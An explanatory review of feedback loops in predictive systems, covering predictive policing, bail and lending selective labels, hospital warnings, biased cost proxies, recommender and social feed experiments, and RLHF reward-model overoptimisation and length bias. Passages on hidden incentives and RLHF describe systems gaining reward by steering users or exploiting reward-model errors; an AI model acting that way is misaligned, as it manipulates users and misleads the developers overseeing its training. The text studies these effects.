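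A later study, Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), came closer to measuring the loop, using data from an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept computing the old boxes without sending them out, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols.

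Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, or roughly 30 per cent, and did not seem to move to neighbouring areas. Traffic incidents appeared to rise, though that result was only marginally significant. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell without a proportional fall in arrests of Black people, so the racial disparity in those arrests grew.

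The loop can therefore raise or lower later forecasts, depending on the crime. Patrols reduce burglaries and robberies, which lowers the next forecast for the same place and sends officers elsewhere. But officers on patrol also find traffic offences, and a system trained on those would keep sending them back. The real system probably contained both kinds of loop, because its inputs included calls about gunfire. Jabri found that these calls rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes where officers patrolled, compared with an average of 0.49.

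Removing the software would not necessarily remove the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both methods concentrated patrols over time. On average, PredPol's method was more accurate and treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over several years. In some settings the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. The simulation assumes that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, which probably makes the loop stronger than it would be in practice.

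### Scoring a model on people it refused

A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return. The court therefore has no record of whether detained defendants would have returned, whereas police receive some reports from places they don't patrol. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that money also affects who goes free, because some defendants cannot pay the bail that a judge sets.

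The court wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a defendant with recorded facts X would fail to return. Its files give only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among defendants whom a judge released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) sets out this distinction. The two differ if judges use information that is missing from the files. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one comes to court with a supportive family. If the judge releases only the defendant with the supportive family, people with this record will appear safe to release, and a model will recommend releasing both.

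The same gap makes it hard to test a model. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 70 fail to return. A new model would release 100 of the 300 defendants the court jailed. The court has no outcomes for those 100, so anywhere from none to all of them might have failed to return. If the court had released everyone, the overall failure rate could have been anywhere from 7 to 37 per cent. The lender in the earlier example accepted 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 repaid, so the repayment rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent.

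Additional assumptions can narrow these ranges. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what selectively recorded outcomes reveal about the accuracy and fairness of decision rules. It derives a range when judges have private information. It derives a single answer by assuming that the recorded facts capture everything relevant to whom the judge releases, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. A court cannot check the first assumption from its own files, and the lender with a fixed threshold violates the second.

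### Using lenient and strict judges

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) avoid guessing the missing outcomes by using the fact that some judges release many more people than others. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, all judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges release people whom the strict ones would have kept in jail, so those people's outcomes are recorded.

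Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 70 fail to return to court. To test a model at the strict judge's release rate, an analyst ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by predicted risk and removes the riskiest 200. The court already knows whether the remaining 700 returned. If 50 of them did not, the model's failure rate is 5 per cent of all 1,000 cases, compared with 7 per cent for the strict judge.

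Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction because it shrinks the lenient judge's list of releases. It works even if the judges saw things that aren't in the files. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Lakkaraju and colleagues used it on bail data and found that algorithms could do better than some judges. They also applied it to health care and insurance.

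But contraction can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. In the example, it also leaves the lenient judge's 100 detentions in place, so it tests the combination of the model and that judge. If the model would have released many of those 100 people, the result may not show how the model would perform alone. The estimate is also noisy if the lenient judge handled few cases.

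D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes later statistical work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies and improves the existing heuristics for such comparisons and applies the results to a real criminal justice setting.

Differences in leniency between judges provide no information about the outcomes of people whom every judge would refuse. One proposal is to record a bad outcome for anyone whom many decision-makers consistently reject. That may be sensible when their agreement reflects expertise. If they share a prejudice, the prejudice enters the training data, and a model that repeats it will score well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* notes that some defendants are legally ineligible for bail, so reweighting cannot recover their outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated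 Bail Decisions* (2026) argues that every method of filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Automation can make this problem worse. Contraction depends on decision-makers disagreeing about similar cases. When a court or bank replaces them with one model and one threshold, cases with the same score get the same decision, so new records lack the variation that contraction needs. To get that information back, the court or bank would have to approve a random selection of the people the model would refuse.

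### When a prediction changes the outcome

A hospital usually finds out what happened to all its patients, including those a model flagged. But doctors may have treated those patients differently because of the prediction, so the recorded outcome may not be the one the model was meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the contrasting examples of a model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital and one that predicts which will die.

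Suppose the first model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40 per cent chance of readmission. The hospital arranges extra follow-up care, which prevents 30 of the 40 expected readmissions. Suppose the second model gives each of 100 other patients a 90 per cent chance of death, although only 60 would die with full treatment. Doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the forecast, and 98 die.

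| Prediction and response | Forecast | With usual care | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct readmission warning, extra care | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Exaggerated death forecast, treatment withdrawn | 90 | 60 | 98 |

Judged by the hospital's records, the first model overstates risk by a factor of four, while the second looks accurate, or even as if it understates risk slightly. If a hospital kept whichever model better matched its recorded outcomes, it would drop the one that prevented 30 readmissions and keep the one that caused 38 deaths. The second case also meets Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy.

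*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* treats life support for comatose patients as a case of missing outcomes, because when doctors withdraw it, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with it. A hospital that marks these outcomes as unknown has the same missing-data problem as the bail court, but if it records them as deaths, each one counts as a correct prediction by the model.

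Retraining can undo a useful warning system. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives an example in which people's risk of a bad outcome ranges from about 38 to 62 per cent. A model flags everyone above 50 per cent, and treatment prevents the bad outcome in all of them, which cuts the overall rate from 50 to about 22 per cent. The next model is trained on these results, in which the people at highest risk never have bad outcomes, so it stops flagging them. Treatment stops, and the rate returns to 50 per cent. Another round of retraining would restore the original warnings, so the system would alternate between working and failing, like the threshold example in the previous section.

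A department that uses crime forecasts well could make the same mistake. If patrols cut burglary by 30 per cent in the forecast areas, the new records understate how much burglary there would be without the patrols.

Boeken and colleagues argue that a warning system should predict baseline risk, the risk if nobody used the system. Data from before the system was introduced can provide this at first, but they become outdated as patients and treatments change. Later data can also help, once corrected for the system's influence, if the hospital records the steps through which the warning affected patients, such as which treatment each one received. This correction assumes that the relation between those steps and the outcome is the same with and without the system. That assumption would fail if warnings also affected patients in ways nobody recorded, such as by prompting nurses to check flagged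 patients more often.

They also suggest judging a system by its deployment effect, the average outcome with the system in use minus the average outcome without it. In the table, the first model's effect is 30 fewer readmissions and the second's is 38 more deaths, so this measure ranks them correctly. Updates can be judged in a similar way. In Boeken and colleagues' example, replacing the working model with its retrained successor raises the rate of bad outcomes by 28 points, even though the successor fits the latest data better.

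A hospital can measure these effects directly by randomising which wards or patients get the system, but this is sometimes impractical or unethical. Without randomisation, the hospital needs the same kind of additional records and assumptions as it does to correct for baseline risk. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices that American regulators approved between 2015 and 2020. In that review, most evaluations took place before deployment, when a model's predictions could not yet have affected anyone's treatment.

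## What happens when the recorded outcome stands in for the one that is wanted?

A hospital can record an outcome accurately for every patient and still train its model on the wrong quantity. American health systems run programmes that give extra care to people with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so many systems use commercial software to pick the patients who would benefit most. Nobody records need directly, and developers often train this software to predict how much each patient's care will cost instead.

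Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used product of this type. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who got additional help, and removing the disparity would have raised that share to 46.5 per cent.

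The gap arises because spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that white people are more likely to seek treatment, and so have higher costs than equally sick people from racial minorities. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, costs $8,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the first patient higher, and the second would have to become sicker to get the same score.

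Ordinary testing would miss this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that the cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86 per cent on one measure (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 per cent). The original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes the study's warning that the findings may not apply elsewhere.

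### From a bad label to a loop

The bias in this case came from a bad choice of label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The case is often cited as a feedback loop, but the model would have been just as biased on its first day in use, before its decisions had affected any records.

A feedback loop would form if the extra care changed the spending data used to train the next model. Suppose the programme accepts the patient with $10,000 in costs and refuses the one with $8,000. If additional appointments and tests add $2,000 to the first patient's costs, the gap in the next model's training data doubles to $4,000. But if the programme prevents a hospital stay and saves $3,000, the first patient's costs fall to $7,000 and the next model ranks the refused patient higher. The loop could therefore widen the disparity or reverse it. Obermeyer and colleagues' result doesn't settle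 which would happen, because it is evidence about the label, not about how extra care affects spending.

Hardt's theorem is no protection here, because the signal that retraining preserves is spending, with the unequal access still in it.

### Clicks and exposure

Social media companies have a vaguer goal than hospitals. They want to keep people entertained so that they stay and see advertisements, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that this goal doesn't tell a program which post to show next. Most platforms therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicking, liking, replying or lingering. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023.

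People can only click on items the platform has shown them. Suppose it shows one video 900 times and gets 90 clicks, and shows another 100 times and gets 10. People click on each video one time in ten, yet the first has nine times as many clicks. The records reflect what the platform chose to show as well as what people like, which is called exposure bias.

If the platform divides the next 1,000 displays in proportion to total clicks, the first video again gets 900 displays and about 90 clicks. The original split can last indefinitely, even if it came from a coin toss. The urn model of policing had the same flaw. If the platform gives the leading video more than its proportional share, the split becomes more uneven.

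Dividing clicks by displays fixes this simple example, although the estimate is noisier for the second video, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points compared with 1 for the first. It doesn't fix the other problem, that a misleading thumbnail can produce a high click rate for a video nobody enjoys.

### Narrower behaviour and narrower tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates the loop with 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive at each step, and each user chooses one item, favouring those they expect to enjoy and those near the top of their list. The paper compares six recommenders, including one that recommends items at random and an ideal one that is given exactly how much each user would enjoy every item.

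To isolate the effect of the loop, the researchers trained each system once in some runs and retrained it at every step in others. They then paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in the pair's choices as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. Similar people like similar things, so some overlap is desirable, and the researchers therefore compared the measured overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

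After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, every system except the random one raised the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who lost enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their neighbours'.

The loop also distorts testing. Developers usually test a recommender on past choices that they held back from training, but an earlier recommender influenced those choices. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour systems resembling the one that gathered the data. For example, many researchers use ratings from MovieLens, a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering. This method looks for patterns in many users' past choices. Tests on MovieLens ratings probably overstate how well it works.

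Real tastes may change too. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled one user whose interest in an item moved by a small step after every display, one way if the user clicked and the other way if not. The chance of a click was 50 per cent at an interest of 0, 73 per cent at 1 and 88 per cent at 2. If clicks raise interest, each display adds 0.46 of a step on average when interest is 1 and 0.76 when it is 2, so interest grows faster as it rises.

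The simulation had 100 items and displayed five at a time. Under four of the five recommenders, both the displays and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth recommender chose items at random, and the user's interests drifted much more slowly.

A recommender given the user's exact current interests drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks. Adding small random errors to this information sped up the drift further, because the errors helped the recommender find items that reinforced interest more quickly. Larger errors slowed the drift. Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedies were continual random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items.

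Both sets of results come from simulations whose rules the researchers chose, and nobody can observe a real person's interests directly. Comparing the two is still useful, because in one of them choices narrowed even though tastes stayed fixed. A platform that sees its users' choices narrowing therefore can't conclude from this alone that their tastes have narrowed.

### What engagement ranking selects

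Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed vary.

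| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

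Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without the algorithm. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. A company that chose between the two feeds by time spent would keep the one whose political tweets its users liked less, and would then train the next version on what users did in that feed.

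Asking people what they want is not a complete solution. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell. But the fall in partisanship came mainly from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better.

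Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined how such a mismatch might sustain itself on X (formerly Twitter). They compared the stated values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to go against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

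Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly the other way, perhaps because they were arguing. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, but X's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total if all other engagement were likes. X could therefore show users more posts like the ones they argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

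Changing which kinds of engagement a platform rewards can also change what people write. In 2018 Facebook began favouring posts that it expected to prompt "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares. Internal documents leaked in 2021 showed that the company's researchers had warned that the change rewarded outrage, and that publishers and political parties were adjusting their posts in response. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) similarly found that posts about political opponents attracted more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, although this was a correlation.

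### Gaining by changing the users

A recommender can also become more accurate by making its users easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers. If the remaining readers are more predictable, the recommender's accuracy rises even though it doesn't serve anyone better.

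A recommender has an incentive to do this whenever doing so would raise its score, but many training methods never lead it to act on that incentive. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They worry that an apparently harmless change in training could reveal it, and they built very simple tests to find out when that happens.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training almost never exploited this, because it adjusted each guess using only the current error.

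Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. A copy that has made its own later tasks easier scores well and gets copied. With large populations, the programs often learned the bad guess, even though the measure of error had not changed.

The second test showed that a program can also fail without this outer layer of selection. Cooperating reduced the immediate reward by half a point but added a point at the next step, and the program was supposed to maximise only immediate reward. Yet under Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and it attributed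 that reward to the current action.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users used the service less if the top article bored them. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. When systems were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can exploit the incentive.

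The proposed fix was to keep moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that another program would benefit from any change it made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Companies run randomised tests of different rankings and keep the ones that bring users back, and this process can serve as the outer layer in place of an algorithm. If one version brings users back by changing their tastes, the test will favour it, even if nobody intended that and the ranking program itself optimises only for the next click. This is an extrapolation from toy systems, not evidence that any commercial recommender works this way. The same incentive could arise in chatbots trained on their users' approval.

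### Experiments with real platforms

Experiments on real platforms mostly find smaller effects than the simulations might suggest. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three used fixed rules to pick from YouTube's recommendations.

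On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the most partisan ones. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos had mostly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

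This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations, on their own, now lead people to ever more extreme videos. It provides little evidence about the period before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content. The comparison may also miss a feedback loop between recommendations and tastes. The real viewers were already getting recommendations from YouTube when they made their choices, so the preferences attributed to them may partly reflect earlier recommendations, and the automated accounts had no tastes that could change.

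During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. The political content these users saw changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a related experiment that reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Time on Facebook hardly changed. People engaged less with like-minded content in total, but they engaged with a larger share of what they did see. A ranking system trained on that rate could respond by showing more like-minded content.

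Switching an algorithm off may not reveal the effects it had while it was on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

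The likely reason is that people who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and kept following them. By the end, their chronological feeds contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. In terms of Hardt's model, the algorithm had changed the signal, so removing the algorithm did not restore the old signal. The algorithm therefore also influenced the chronological feeds in Milli and colleagues' audit, as they acknowledge.

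Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences without changing the result, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The effect may also be specific to X in 2023, since its algorithm favoured conservative posts.

TikTok is harder to study in this way because its main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with automated accounts and found systematic differences between what TikTok showed accounts that had started with Republican videos and what it showed accounts that had started with Democratic ones. They measured exposure and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

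None of these experiments can measure what an algorithm does to a whole platform. They assign individual users to different feeds, but everyone still sees posts from the same pool. If engagement ranking has led people to write angrier posts, users with the chronological feed see those posts too, and comparing the two groups will understate the effect.

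## How do reward models and the models they train shape each other?

In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The trained chatbot writes answers unlike the ones people compared, so the reward model gives its highest scores to answers nobody has checked.

### From picks to scores

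A pick shows which answer a person preferred, but not by how much. Developers usually turn picks into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

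Developers then train the chatbot to raise its score, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity to maximise in this form:

r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the chance that the chatbot gives answer y to question x, π₀(y|x) is that chance for the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The log term, averaged over the chatbot's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has drifted from the starting model, in units called nats.

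The penalty limits how far the chatbot moves, but it does not distinguish earned points from mistaken ones. At the ideal solution, a lead of g points multiplies an answer's starting frequency relative to another answer by exp(g/λ). With λ = 0.1, a mistaken half-point multiplies an answer's frequency relative to an equally good one by about 148.

### Why high scores mislead

Some answers score highly partly because the reward model happens to err in their favor. Suppose the true quality of answers and the reward model's errors are independent, bell-shaped and equally spread out. An answer that scores two points above the mean is then expected to be only one point above the mean in true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this kind of noise wastes effort but cannot make quality fall, because a higher score still means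 a better answer on average.

A chatbot's answers can get worse as they become less like those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra words have stopped helping. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses overoptimisation as this kind of shift and shows that standard RLHF may fail to produce the best chatbot even with unlimited training data. Similarly, a lender would learn nothing about self-employed borrowers from more files on salaried ones.

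### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring this with human labels would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Then they optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

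Best-of-n: R(d) = d(u − v d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(u − v log d)

The constant u (α in the paper) describes the early gain, and v (β in the paper) describes how quickly it turns into a loss. Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = u/(2v), and it loses all its gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks where log d = u/v − 1 and loses all its gain at about 2.7 times that distance. The small reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the loss.

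Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller v. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

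Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement learning formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

How far can a given number of comparisons take a chatbot? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain:

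σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model picked the better answer in each comparison. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000. With p = 1, that 500-fold increase raises the data limit by less than 40 per cent.

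This limit assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good. Repeated rounds break that assumption, because later pairs come from a chatbot that earlier picks have improved.

### Collecting new comparisons

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely stop after one round. Developers keep updating the comparisons, reward models and even test questions. New pairs of responses from the latest chatbot provide evidence where the old reward model was weakest.

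Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough prediction of the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, each gains (d/k)(u − v log(d/k)), and the total is

d(u − v log d + v log k)

Using k rounds instead of one long round adds v d log k to the gain, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. The prediction assumes that u and v stay constant and that the distances add up.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of reward-model and chatbot training, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated labeller. They trained a 410-million-parameter chatbot against reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model and trained the chatbot for 6,000 steps. They compared options for three design choices.

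| Design choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Latest round; fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the best gold scores |
| Reward model used for training | Latest; average or minimum score of all so far; one model with averaged weights | Similar at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, combining scores came close to pooling data |
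| Starting point for the chatbot | Original model; last round's model; a blend of earlier models | The original was most reliable |

Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once drift passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, all three ways of handling the comparisons prevented this. Gains diminished after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained regardless of the researchers' choices. In every round, the distributions of the two models' scores diverged again at high drift, which was not visible from average scores alone.

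Fitting the reward model to only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though it used no more data than the first round. The source of the comparisons therefore matters as well as their number. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better, so pooling probably helps mostly because it provides four times as much data by the end.

Starting each round from the last round's chatbot was risky because once that chatbot had badly overoptimised, a better reward model usually could not fix it. Restarting from the original model avoids this but limits how much later rounds can build on earlier ones.

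Wolf and colleagues also connect the loop to performative prediction. In these terms, a reward model is stable if refitting it on the new chatbot's answers would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence guarantee generally does not apply, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the chatbot trained against it.

The experiments leave a lot uncertain about commercial chatbots. Wolf and colleagues' models were tiny by comparison, and their labeller applied one fixed standard that was correct by definition, whereas real people disagree, get tired and make mistakes. Random mistakes may be tolerable, since the gain still grew in roughly the same way when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the picks. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may no longer hold once chatbots can manipulate a reward model, which the GPT-3 models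 they used could not do.

New rounds of data collection can also miss good answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that ordinary collection relies on the chatbot's own randomness for variety. If the chatbot almost never writes in a certain style, people will rarely get to compare answers in that style with others.

### When retraining does not help

Accurate new labels may not be enough if the reward model is too simple. Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". Trained on comparisons of answers around 100 words long, it scores longer answers higher, so the chatbot moves to 400-word answers. Trained on comparisons of those, it scores shorter answers higher, and the chatbot returns to short ones. If developers keep only the latest comparisons,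 this cycle can continue forever, much like the alternating predictions in the threshold example.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study a related failure in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed, although the chatbot's answers will affect the next version of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues calculate this effect and add it to the training objective. Answers that the reward model overrates then lose points, because accurate labels would soon lower their scores, and underrated answers gain points.

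In one simulation, standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away from it, while a corrected version reached it. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. Giving the reward model more capacity could make standard training work much better.

They also tested a chatbot with one billion parameters on 817 questions. Leaving out ties, a model judge preferred the corrected chatbot to the standard one 63 per cent of the time. However, the corrected chatbot's training used the simulated labeller to help choose which answers to learn from, and the standard method did not. A corrected version without this help won 55 per cent of the time, again leaving out ties, which occurred on 374 questions. These comparisons suggest that the correction helps, but they do not show that repeated standard training made the chatbot worse.

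### Length bias

Now suppose the labels themselves are wrong because people pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a perfect reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would score the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the estimate of this bias more precise but would not remove it. The standard error of the 60 per cent estimate would fall from about five percentage points with 100 comparisons to about half a point with 10,000.

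If people similar to the annotators judge the finished chatbot, they will prefer its padded answers to equally good short ones 60 per cent of the time. The annotators, the reward model and the evaluation all share this bias, so padding raises the chatbot's score without improving its answers.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in three datasets. They compared ordinary RLHF with training that rewarded only closeness to a target length, set above the starting model's average. Language models imitating human annotators judged the results. The table gives lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

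| Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of score gain not explained by length | Win rate over starting model, RLHF | Win rate, length-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (WebGPT) | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Votes on technical answers (Stack) | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Model-written examples (RLCD) | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

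Length-only training did almost as well as the full method. Singhal and colleagues caution that their simulated judges may favour length, but the judges did not simply choose the longer answer. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from length-only training.

Annotators' preferences do not fully explain the reward models' bias toward longer answers. In the WebGPT data, annotators chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the correlation between length and reward score was 0.72. The reward models' predictions had low confidence for most pairs, and the confident ones mostly favored the longer answer.

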